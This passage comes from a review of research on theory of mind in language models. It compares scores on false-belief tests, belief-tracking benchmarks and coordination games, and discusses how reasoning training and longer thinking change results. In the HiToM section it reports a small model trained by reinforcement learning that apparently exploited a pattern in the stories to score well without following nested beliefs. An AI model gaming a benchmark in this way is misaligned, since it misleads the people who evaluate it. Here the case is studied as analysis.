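Wrong answers in the same study also need careful interpretation. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's new curtains are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, though the correct answer is no. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It had made the inference but usually didn't state it when asked directly. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original question, but apparently because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

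### Near-perfect scores and two exceptions

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported how four newer models did on a set of psychological tests. Most language models from 2023 had done worse on these tests than children aged 7 to 10. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen his stories in training.

The researchers altered the stories in seven ways, with two questions for each. A right answer with sound reasoning earned one point. A nearly right answer earned half a point, as did a wrong answer that the model corrected when the researchers asked why it had given it. The last two columns show the total points.

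| Model | Sally-Anne, first order | Sally-Anne, second order | Five kinds of alteration (out of 10) | Kinds 2A and 2B (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 100% | 100% | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | 67% | 9 | 0 |
| Claude, thinking off | 100% | 100% | 7 | 0 |

The models mostly solved five kinds of alteration: a see-through box, a road sign that the driver can't read, a warning from a trusted friend, a label that the character wrote himself, and a phone call telling the character about the move. Nearly every model failed on kinds 2A and 2B. GPT-5 earned half a point on each 2A question, and no model earned any points on 2B.

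These scores come from very few trials. Each Sally-Anne percentage is based on three stories, so Grok 3 mini's 67% means one wrong answer. Each kind of alteration had one story, and every score is 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each model answered each question once. The difference between 8.5 and 10 points could easily be due to chance. The result for 2A and 2B is more convincing because it was the same for all the models, but it still comes from only two stories.

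Some of the lost points may also come from awkwardly worded questions. In one story, Jake's friend has told him that a shoe box contains toys. The question reads, "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" R1 first inferred that Jake had no reason to be delighted, but then treated the statement as part of the story and concluded that he must be.

The models also did well on the more advanced tests. They made no errors on stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and only a few on sarcasm and double bluffs. On the test that reaches the fifth order of belief, three of the four models made errors at the third order but none at the fourth or fifth. These three models missed the same questions, so those questions were probably hard for some reason other than the depth of nesting.

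### The flower on the suitcase

The 2B story goes like this:

1. Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school.
2. Lin takes the flower off the chest, puts it on top of a suitcase and leaves.
3. Adu comes back and enters the room. He doesn't know what happened while he was away.
4. Where will Adu look for the flower?

In the standard story, the object is inside a closed container, so Adu would stay mistaken until he opened one. Here the flower is in plain view, so he should see it when he walks in, and the expected answer is the suitcase. Claude listed the events correctly but called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. In 2A, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, so Adu should again be able to see it.

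De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they can't picture the scene. A person who imagines the room sees the flower immediately, while a model has to work out in words that an object on top of a suitcase is uncovered, that Adu can therefore see it from the door, and that seeing it will correct his belief.

Claude's phrase suggests another explanation. The model may match the story to a famous test and give that test's usual answer, whether or not the details still support it. Ullman made the same criticism of GPT-3.5.

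The other alterations help decide between these explanations. The phone-call story has the same plot as the Sally-Anne test, with one detail that changes the answer, and every model with thinking on got full marks. The mislabelled box is also a classic test, and all of these models except Grok 3 mini got full marks when the box was see-through. So recognising a familiar plot doesn't always make them ignore the details. But both of these stories state the important point, whereas in 2A and 2B the reader has to infer it. The phone-call story says that Adu believes what Lin tells him, and the box story says that "you can see what is inside" the box.

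This favours the first explanation, although "no mental picture" may be too strong. The models missed a single inference that fits in one sentence, perhaps because the plot was so familiar. Adding "Adu can see the top of the suitcase from the door" to the story would test this. If models then answered correctly, the problem would be the missing inference, but if they still chose the chest, they would be following the familiar plot despite a stated fact.

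The models' answer is also easier to defend than a score of zero implies. People don't normally "look for" something in front of them, so the question suggests that Adu hasn't seen the flower, and so does the statement that he doesn't know what happened. De Haan and colleagues didn't test people on these stories, and Strachan's participants failed half of a similar set.

### Size and the word "thinks"

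Two studies from 2026 used the 192 passages introduced at the start, which vary the wording and the order of events, to test open-weight models. The models did not have to write an answer. For example, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers ended the passage with "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible next words:

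log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value means the model favours the old location, which is the right answer only if David missed the move.

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. In 14 of them, the log odds changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the best score was 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in model size.

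The 613 people who had taken the same test, each on one passage, scored 82.7%, which is higher than every model but well below the near-perfect scores of Strachan's participants on ordinary false-belief stories. Human scores evidently depend a lot on the passages and on how people take the test, so matching the human score on one set of false-belief stories may not mean much on another.

*Traces of Social Competence* examined 17 models and separated the passages by what the character had seen. The study found that larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief controls. These are the results for OLMo 2, which comes in four sizes, at the end of its initial training on text:

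| Passage and final sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get the wine from" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks the wine is in" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get the wine from" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks the wine is in" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

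The average rises steadily with model size, but it hides errors in opposite directions. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model attributed a false belief to David in most passages, even when he had watched Marta move the wine. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always sent him to the fridge, even when he had missed the move. Both models' answers depended little on what David had seen. The 32-billion-parameter model did much better, except on the true-belief passages with "thinks".

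To test whether the word itself caused this, the researchers measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model differed between passages with and without "thinks". When they added that difference while the model read passages without the word, the model became more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, which raised its accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief ones. Subtracting the difference mostly had the opposite effect, so "thinks" does make this model more likely to attribute a false belief.

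The effect of "thinks" was about equally strong in these 17 models regardless of size, but it grew with model size in Trott and colleagues' larger sample. Neither study included closed frontier models, and the method measures only a model's immediate next-word prediction. The results therefore provide little evidence about a 2026 chatbot that reasons before it answers, though reasoning models also make true-belief errors.

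### When new evidence should change a belief

Because strong models now do well on standard stories, researchers have written harder ones. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when a character has enough evidence to change her mind. It adapts some of its stories from the set that includes Noor, the barista whose coworker swaps oat milk for almond milk. In the new version, Noor has enough evidence to conclude that the milk is almond if she tastes the foam and finds it light and almond-like, but not if she only notices an almond milk carton nearby.

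The test has 2,415 such clues, all described in text. For each clue, a model must determine whether the character should change her belief and then choose what she believes afterwards.

| Who answered | Should the belief change? | What does she now believe? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 85.3% | 74.6% |
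| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Three graduate students | 94.3% | 93.8% |

The study includes Qwen and MiniMax models from 2026, but its newest closed model is GPT-4o, so the best models of 2026 might do better.

The models' main error was attributing belief changes to characters too readily. Even MiniMax M2.5 was 46 points more accurate when the evidence was sufficient than when it was relevant but too weak. Across all the models, 49.4% of answers after weak evidence were that the character now held the new belief, and 25.9% were that she was now uncertain. At most a quarter were the correct answer, that she kept her old belief.

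An older model that answers with the marble's real location makes a similar mistake, because it also assumes the character learns things too easily. Still, some of these answers are reasonable, since anyone who saw an almond milk carton beside her cup might wonder what was in it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a character may keep her belief but become less confident in it, yet answering that she is uncertain still counts as wrong. The 49.4% is therefore better evidence of a real failure than the 25.9%.

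### Right answers from a wrong record of beliefs

Most tests score only a model's answer to a question. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead asks models to read a story and list everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look in the box. But if it also lists that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, it has made a mistake, because Bob didn't see her move the ball.

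The test covers 895 stories with 22,343 expected beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 61.6%. All the models were better at extracting a story's facts than at working out who believed them.

In a second task, models received the expected beliefs and had to label them. GPT-5 got 82.9% of its labels right overall, but only 66.9% of the labels for whether a piece of information is private to one person, shared by some or public. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 66.9% on these labels, and no model exceeded 75% on them. The FANToM questions that are hardest for models are also about who has a piece of information.

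Listing beliefs and answering questions turned out to be quite different skills. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed someone as knowing about an event that happened in their absence. Correct answers therefore don't guarantee a consistent account of who knows what. The answers weren't necessarily lucky, though, since the model may not have used the list to reach them.

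The absolute scores are less reliable than these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the expected lists, and its lists scored only 72.9% against human lists for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether each model's entries matched the expected ones. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with people less often, raised the scores by 14 to 19 points.

### Stating a belief and using it

The chips in a can of Pringles have gone mouldy. Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the checkout. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ask three questions about two-sentence stories like this one:

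- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

All three answers depend on the fact that Mary can't see into the can. The test has 1,147 stories, and guessing would score 50% on each question. An updated version of the study added newer models.

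| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that a character like Mary was unaware of the problem. Yet in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she knew, and in 60% it judged her behaviour unreasonable. GPT-5 is the newest of the 21 models in the study, but it was worse at both predicting and judging behaviour than o1-preview, which OpenAI released about a year earlier.

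Scores far below 50% can't come from confusion alone, because a confused model would be right about half the time. The models seem to have answered from their own knowledge of the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and gave the same answer.

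The judgment question is ambiguous, since "reasonable" could mean that buying the chips was a good idea given the facts. If a model reads it that way, a low judgment score reflects a different standard rather than a failure to use what Mary believes. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human annotators agreed that the expected action was the likely one, and they report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions.

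Rocca and colleagues describe this gap with a distinction that Matthew Riemer and others drew in 2024. Literal theory of mind is the ability to track or predict what other people think and do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to make good decisions. Questions about beliefs measure only the literal kind, but an assistant that works with people also needs the functional kind. SimpleToM doesn't fully test the functional kind either, because predicting what Mary will do is still answering a question about her.

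Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore made models act, in a game based on Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice that people can agree on without communicating because it stands out to all of them, such as the clock in a station when two friends have forgotten to arrange a meeting place. In the game, two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Each sees the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

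| What the players know | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to choose a sewing word, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

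Both players also know which of these situations they are in. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two situations. In the third it did poorly unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models scored only about 20–30% in the second situation. In the third they scored around 10–30% with that instruction. Without it they almost always failed, usually because a player chose the word for its own profession.

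In their written reasoning, the models often got the other player's knowledge wrong, which is a failure of literal theory of mind. But in many games they described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words. These games are the clearest evidence that a model can state what someone knows and fail to act on it.

This was a pilot study, with only ten games for each combination of situation and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the words may have suited its associations. Most of the other models were much smaller, which could explain part of its lead. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so it is unclear how often two people would both choose "bicycle".

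Models answer "Where will Sally look?" almost perfectly. The question is already about behaviour, so they can evidently get from a belief to an action in that story. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between stating beliefs and using them. SimpleToM's stories never state that the character is unaware of the problem, so models get no explicit cue that the character's point of view matters. Their difficulty may be in realising that it does.

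An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this. They first asked a model whether the character was aware of the problem, then included that question and the model's answer when they asked about behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour, but only from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect on either model.

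So these models could usually predict behaviour correctly once they were given the relevant belief. But the researchers had to know which belief was relevant in order to supply it. Someone who asks an assistant to guess what Mary will do next won't normally start by asking whether she can see through the can, so the assistant has to think of that question itself.

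## What reasoning training and longer thinking change

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a character has seen or missed. On one test, some of them became so prone to attributing false beliefs that they did so even for characters who had missed nothing.

### When the opposite error takes over

Paraphrased ToMi is a version of ToMi, a 2019 test made up of Sally-Anne stories built from templates. Researchers had GPT-3 reword the templates, so the stories describe actions less directly. Kim and colleagues used Paraphrased ToMi in their 2025 study of thought-tracing, and de Haan and colleagues later reproduced many of the scores.

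| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
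| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 58.8% |

o1-preview scored 100% on false-belief stories, up from GPT-4o's 38.5%, but 36% on the controls, down from 80.5%. GPT-4o mostly treated characters as if they knew where the object was, while o1-preview mostly treated them as if they didn't. All the models answered nearly every factual question correctly, so the errors didn't come from losing track of the object.

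The same reversal happens within o3-mini as reasoning effort goes up, although its average stays at 64%. Assuming each wrong answer names the other location, o3-mini at low effort attributed a false belief in 62.5% of the stories where the character had one and in 34.5% of those where she didn't. At high effort, the figures were 99.5% and 71.5%. The difference is 28 points both times, so extra thinking made o3-mini more likely to call characters mistaken but no better at telling which ones were.

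Kim and colleagues write that true-belief accuracy gets worse as effort increases. De Haan and colleagues point out that this isn't true of o1, whose accuracy on the true-belief controls rose from 37% to 49% while its false-belief accuracy stayed above 95%. More thinking seems to have helped o1 tell true-belief stories from false-belief ones, although it still got about half of the controls wrong.

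The shift can occur without reasoning training. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its false-belief accuracy by 37.5 points and lowered its true-belief accuracy by 22.5. The other three ordinary models in the study, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, moved in the same directions, though Alibaba's lost only three points on the true-belief controls. Reasoning training also doesn't always produce the shift. QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did very well on the controls and badly on the false-belief stories, like an ordinary model that answers directly.

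The scores don't explain why the errors reversed. A model that thinks for longer may be more likely to recognise the plot of a false-belief test and assume that someone is mistaken. It may also require proof that the character saw the move, which a reworded story might not clearly provide. GPT-5.5 did something similar on FANToM, where its answer cast doubt on whether Cash had taken in a conversation he was part of.

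The reversal is avoidable, though. With notes from thought-tracing on what a character had perceived, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 44.5% to 62% on false-belief stories and from 70% to 80.5% on the controls. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B also improved on both. GPT-4o still lost 13 points on the controls but gained 46 on the false-belief stories.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5 made the same kind of error in the story about the flower on the suitcase, assuming that Adu would still be mistaken after he walked in. That is only one story, and finding out whether 2026 models have the same tendency would require testing them on both kinds of story at several effort settings.

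### Thinking helps on some benchmarks and not on others

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three benchmarks:

- HiToM has stories in which characters enter a room, move an object and leave one after another. Its questions go up to the fourth order, and some characters deceive others.
- ToMATO has conversations between two characters, with questions up to the second order about their beliefs, feelings and intentions.
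- ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, mostly at the first order.

The table shows the change in accuracy from each ordinary model to its reasoning counterpart.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
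| Qwen 3 8B, thinking off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

The reasoning models did better in all five comparisons on ToMBench and worse in all five on ToMATO, though one of the ToMATO differences was only half a point. Results on HiToM were mixed. Only the Qwen comparisons isolate the effect of thinking, because they use the same trained model with thinking switched on or off. Thinking raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on ToMBench's belief questions from 65.6% to 83.3%, but lowered its overall scores on ToMATO and HiToM.

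Small differences on HiToM don't mean much, since a change in the set-up alone can evidently move a score by six points. Qwen 3 32B without thinking scored 58.6% in one experiment and 52.5% in another. V3's lead over R1 is larger, and it comes from the harder questions. R1 did better on first-order questions, with 76.2% against V3's 65%, but on fourth-order questions it scored 19.6% against V3's 60.8%.

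More reasoning effort also appeared to hurt o3's performance on HiToM, where its score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks. But o3's low-effort score on HiToM is 23 points above GPT-4o's, so these results are compatible with a large benefit from reasoning training.

### Overlong thinking or unfinished answers?

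Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning models fail mainly because they think for too long. In mathematics, a model can check its intermediate steps. They argue that reasoning about beliefs offers fewer such checks, so during a long chain of thought a model can lose track of a character's perspective and abandon a correct first impression.

Their evidence includes the length of R1's replies. On HiToM, its errors cluster at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and harder questions more often led to long, wrong replies. They also tried two ways of cutting the thinking short:

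- They set a limit on the number of tokens a model could use for thinking. When it reached the limit, they closed its chain of thought and made it answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen 3 8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% when it thought freely and 55.8% when it didn't think at all.
- In a method called Slow-to-Fast, they watched for the word "wait", which often comes just before a model rechecks its work or changes strategy. At the third "wait", they ended the thinking and asked for an answer. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM. The effects on ToMBench were small or negative.

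However, the study also capped each reply at 2,048 tokens wherever the cap was adjustable. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging roughly four to five characters in English, so the cap allows about 8,200 to 10,200 characters. R1's errors cluster almost exactly in that range. A reply that hits the cap is cut off mid-thinking and may contain no answer, which would presumably count as wrong.

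Cut-off replies could also explain many of the other results. They would be most common on high-order questions, which need the most working and on which R1 did worst. Ending the thinking early would raise scores by leaving the model room to answer. Qwen 3 32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens. If the 2,048-token cap applied to its ordinary replies, that limit would barely have shortened the thinking, and most of any gain must have come from getting an answer at all.

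The same problem might explain o3's decline. OpenAI's cap on output counts a model's hidden thinking, so higher effort would use more of it. This explanation is an inference, because it is unclear whether Gong and colleagues applied their cap to o3, and they don't report how many replies were cut off in either the paper or its appendix. Rerunning HiToM with a much higher cap and counting the missing answers would test it.

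Cut-off replies probably aren't the full explanation. Kim and colleagues mention no cap on reply length, yet they also found that reasoning models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones on Paraphrased ToMi. R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one. But a hard question could cause both the long thinking and the mistake.

Longer thinking does not always make models worse at reasoning about beliefs. In MMToM-QA, another test in the same study, models answer questions about the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home for an object. R1 used about the same number of lines of thought whether its answer was right or wrong, and raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy on belief questions from 71.6% to 97.1%.

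When the researchers made sure that it finished with an answer, even Qwen 3 8B scored about 15 points higher on HiToM with thinking than without.

### Matching against the answer options

Gong and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, reasoning models often looked for reasons to choose one of the listed options instead of working through the story. When they removed the options from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen 3 8B's score with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without thinking, the Qwen model's score fell from 55.7% to 51%.

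A HiToM question can have 15 options, and a model uses a lot of tokens going through them. Removing the options may have helped partly by letting more replies finish within the token cap. The study doesn't separate this from any effect the options have on the reasoning itself.

The researchers designed a method called Think-to-Match, in which the model reasons before seeing the answer options and then chooses the one closest to its conclusion. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a question can have many reasonable answers. In one ToMATO conversation, Liam tells his friend Ethan that he can see something is bothering him. A model using this method concluded that Liam was worried. It then had to choose between options such as "a bit frustrated" that Ethan isn't being open and "a bit anxious" about raising a sensitive topic, both of which are compatible with worry.

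Multiple-choice options can also make a model look better than it is. In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 conversations that contain white lies, such as a made-up reservation that gets someone out of an invitation. A DeepSeek model chose the right explanation for the lie 75% of the time, but was right only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method, when it had to explain the lie in its own words. Old and new models therefore need to be compared separately on open and multiple-choice questions.

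The same study found no consistent benefit from reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, while DeepSeek R1 did better than V3 on most kinds of question. People scored above 85% on every kind of question, well ahead of all the models.

### Finding an answer more reliably

De Haan and colleagues reach a more favourable view of reasoning models. Part of their evidence comes from Claude, which they could test with thinking on and off. Claude did about equally well in both settings on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. On the test that includes up to fifth-order beliefs, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

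Thinking made the most difference on the altered false-belief stories. Without thinking, Claude lost three points on the five kinds that models mostly solved, half a point on each of six questions. Each time, its answer was nearly right or it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer, because Jake had put the toys in himself. Claude evidently could work this out but didn't before its first answer. However, the follow-up question may have worked as a hint, since Claude's reply began "You're right to question this!", as if the researchers had objected.

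De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly helps models find solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them new ways to reason about minds. They draw on a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others, who argue that reinforcement learning makes a model find right answers more efficiently on problems that the original model could already solve. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

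1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 20% of tries will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. Training that raised its success rate on a single try to 89% would make it far more useful, even if it could already find every solution given enough tries.

To test this idea on theory of mind, de Haan and colleagues suggest giving reasoning models and their base models several tries at each question. On a question with two options, though, a model that guesses has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so repeated tries would not measure its ability. Open questions would work better, as would requiring the reasoning to be correct too.

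Their evidence has other limits. They acknowledge that Claude with thinking off isn't the base model from before reasoning training. Their table for Paraphrased ToMi, like the FANToM scores they reproduce, leaves out GPT-4o's results when it was told to think step by step. GPT-4o averaged 67% on Paraphrased ToMi with that prompt, close to R1's 68.3% and higher than o3-mini's average at any effort setting.

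The reversal on Paraphrased ToMi also complicates their view. If o1-preview only found the right solution more reliably, it should have improved on both kinds of story, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on the controls. Thinking seems to make some models more consistent in whatever approach they take. That helps when the approach suits the story, but a model that treats characters as mistaken will also be wrong more consistently when they aren't.

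### Training directly on belief questions

The best-known reasoning models learned largely from problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model without reasoning training, on theory-of-mind questions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format. They trained seven versions on different combinations of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM (a set of false-belief stories designed to be difficult), using 900 examples from each dataset.

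The trained models did very well on the benchmarks they had trained on. Training on FANToM's two-option belief questions raised accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%. But guessing would score 50%, so the original model usually preferred the wrong option, and just reversing its answers would have raised its accuracy to 73%. The researchers added true-belief and factual questions to the training to discourage such shortcuts.

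The gains didn't carry over to other tests. The trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, a benchmark none of them trained on, compared with 59.2% for the original model. The version trained on FANToM's two-option questions was no better than the original model at listing who knew something in the same kind of conversation (40.9% versus 43%).

HiToM gave the strangest result. A version trained on first-, second- and third-order questions scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those orders, then 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Reasoning about beliefs should get harder with each order, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting a pattern in the stories. They did not identify the pattern, but a HiToM story that Gong and colleagues reproduce suggests one:

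1. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom with a green pepper.
2. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Jacob leaves without moving it.
3. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves. Lucas leaves without moving it.
4. Alexander moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves.

Sophia and Jacob both last saw the pepper in the blue bottle. If a question's chain of beliefs includes either of them, the answer is the bottle. For example, Alexander thinks that Jacob thinks it is there, because Alexander saw Jacob leave before Lily moved it. A fourth-order question includes four of the five characters, so it must include Sophia or Jacob. A model could answer every fourth-order question by naming where the pepper was when the first person left, without following the nested beliefs.

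The next table shows how often that shortcut would give the right answer in this story, counting every possible group of characters once. The other columns show actual accuracy across HiToM.

| Order of question | Shortcut works in this story | Original model | Trained on orders 1–3 | Trained on order 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% |
| Second | 70% | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
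| Third | 90% | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fourth | 100% | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% |

The version trained only on fourth-order questions follows the shortcut's pattern fairly closely, including its poor result on first-order questions. Other stories have different moves, so the match doesn't prove that the model learned this particular shortcut. But it shows how a model that ignores the nesting can do better on deeper questions than on shallower ones.

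It is also a reason for caution about DeepSeek V3's lead over R1. V3 scored about as well on fourth-order questions as on second-order ones, which would be surprising if it were working through each belief in turn. A shortcut of this kind could have kept V3's score steady while R1 ran out of tokens working through the whole chain.

Sarangi and Salam tested only one small model with a modest amount of training data. A larger model trained on many kinds of social situations might learn something more general. But their results show that a high score after training like theirs is weak evidence of a general ability, even when the test includes a higher order of belief than the training did.

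### What the thinking contains

Whether thinking helps may depend on its content as well as its length. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to answer questions about who believes what in stories with 20 actions and several objects. In a simplified example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, then Julia moves it to a leather pouch.

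Different versions of the model learned to write different kinds of working:

| Working written before the answer | Median length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each event, followed by where everything is and what everyone believes | 852 tokens | 86.6% |
| Each event and what it changed, without the full list | 648 tokens | 43.8% |
| Only the sentences that matter for the question | 38 tokens | 69.4% |

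Retelling the story took hundreds of tokens and gave the worst result. The model did best when it kept an up-to-date record of everyone's beliefs, so it could continue from the latest entry without going back over the story. When the researchers had the model write the full record less often, accuracy gradually fell to the level of a model that answered without writing out any reasoning.

The model learned these formats by imitating examples, not through reinforcement learning, and it is far smaller than any current chatbot. Still, the result fits with the success of thought-tracing. The most useful step in that method was asking what a character had perceived, and removing it lowered GPT-4o's average on Paraphrased ToMi by 16 points.

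The content of the thinking may also matter when users state false beliefs. DeepSeek R1 confirmed only 14.4% of such beliefs on KaBLE, but it always thinks before it answers, so we can't compare this with its score without thinking. However, when open-weight models used their chains of thought to check the facts, they usually got these questions wrong. Longer thinking would hardly help if the model used it to check the facts instead of considering what the user believes.

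Keeping a running record can make a model less accurate when its working is disrupted. Nadgir and colleagues also trained models to solve equations, with some versions writing out the current equation after every step. These versions were right 97.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for versions that never wrote it out. But when the researchers inserted random extra steps into the working, the record-keeping models became less accurate than the others, because they tended to carry an error from one line into the next. The researchers didn't report this test for the belief stories. If the same thing happens there, a model that wrongly records early on that Sally missed the move could make no further mistakes in its reasoning and still answer that she will look in the basket.

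One remedy is to check each belief update before continuing. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues break a story into a series of these updates and train a second model to score each one. This improved theory-of-mind reasoning by using more computation when answering, without changing the design of the model that answers. The checker's training data came from a simulator that works out each belief by formal rules. Such rules suit stories about who saw an object move, but in ordinary conversation it is rarely so clear what each person has taken in.

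## When a finding about an old model applies to a new one

By the time research on language models appears, newer models have usually replaced the ones it tested. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the median age of the models was 474 days when the results went online. Many papers still draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about particular models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts do this.

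Researchers can check whether an old finding holds for a new model by rerunning the test, but they can easily mistake differences in how the test was run for differences between the models.

### What has to stay the same

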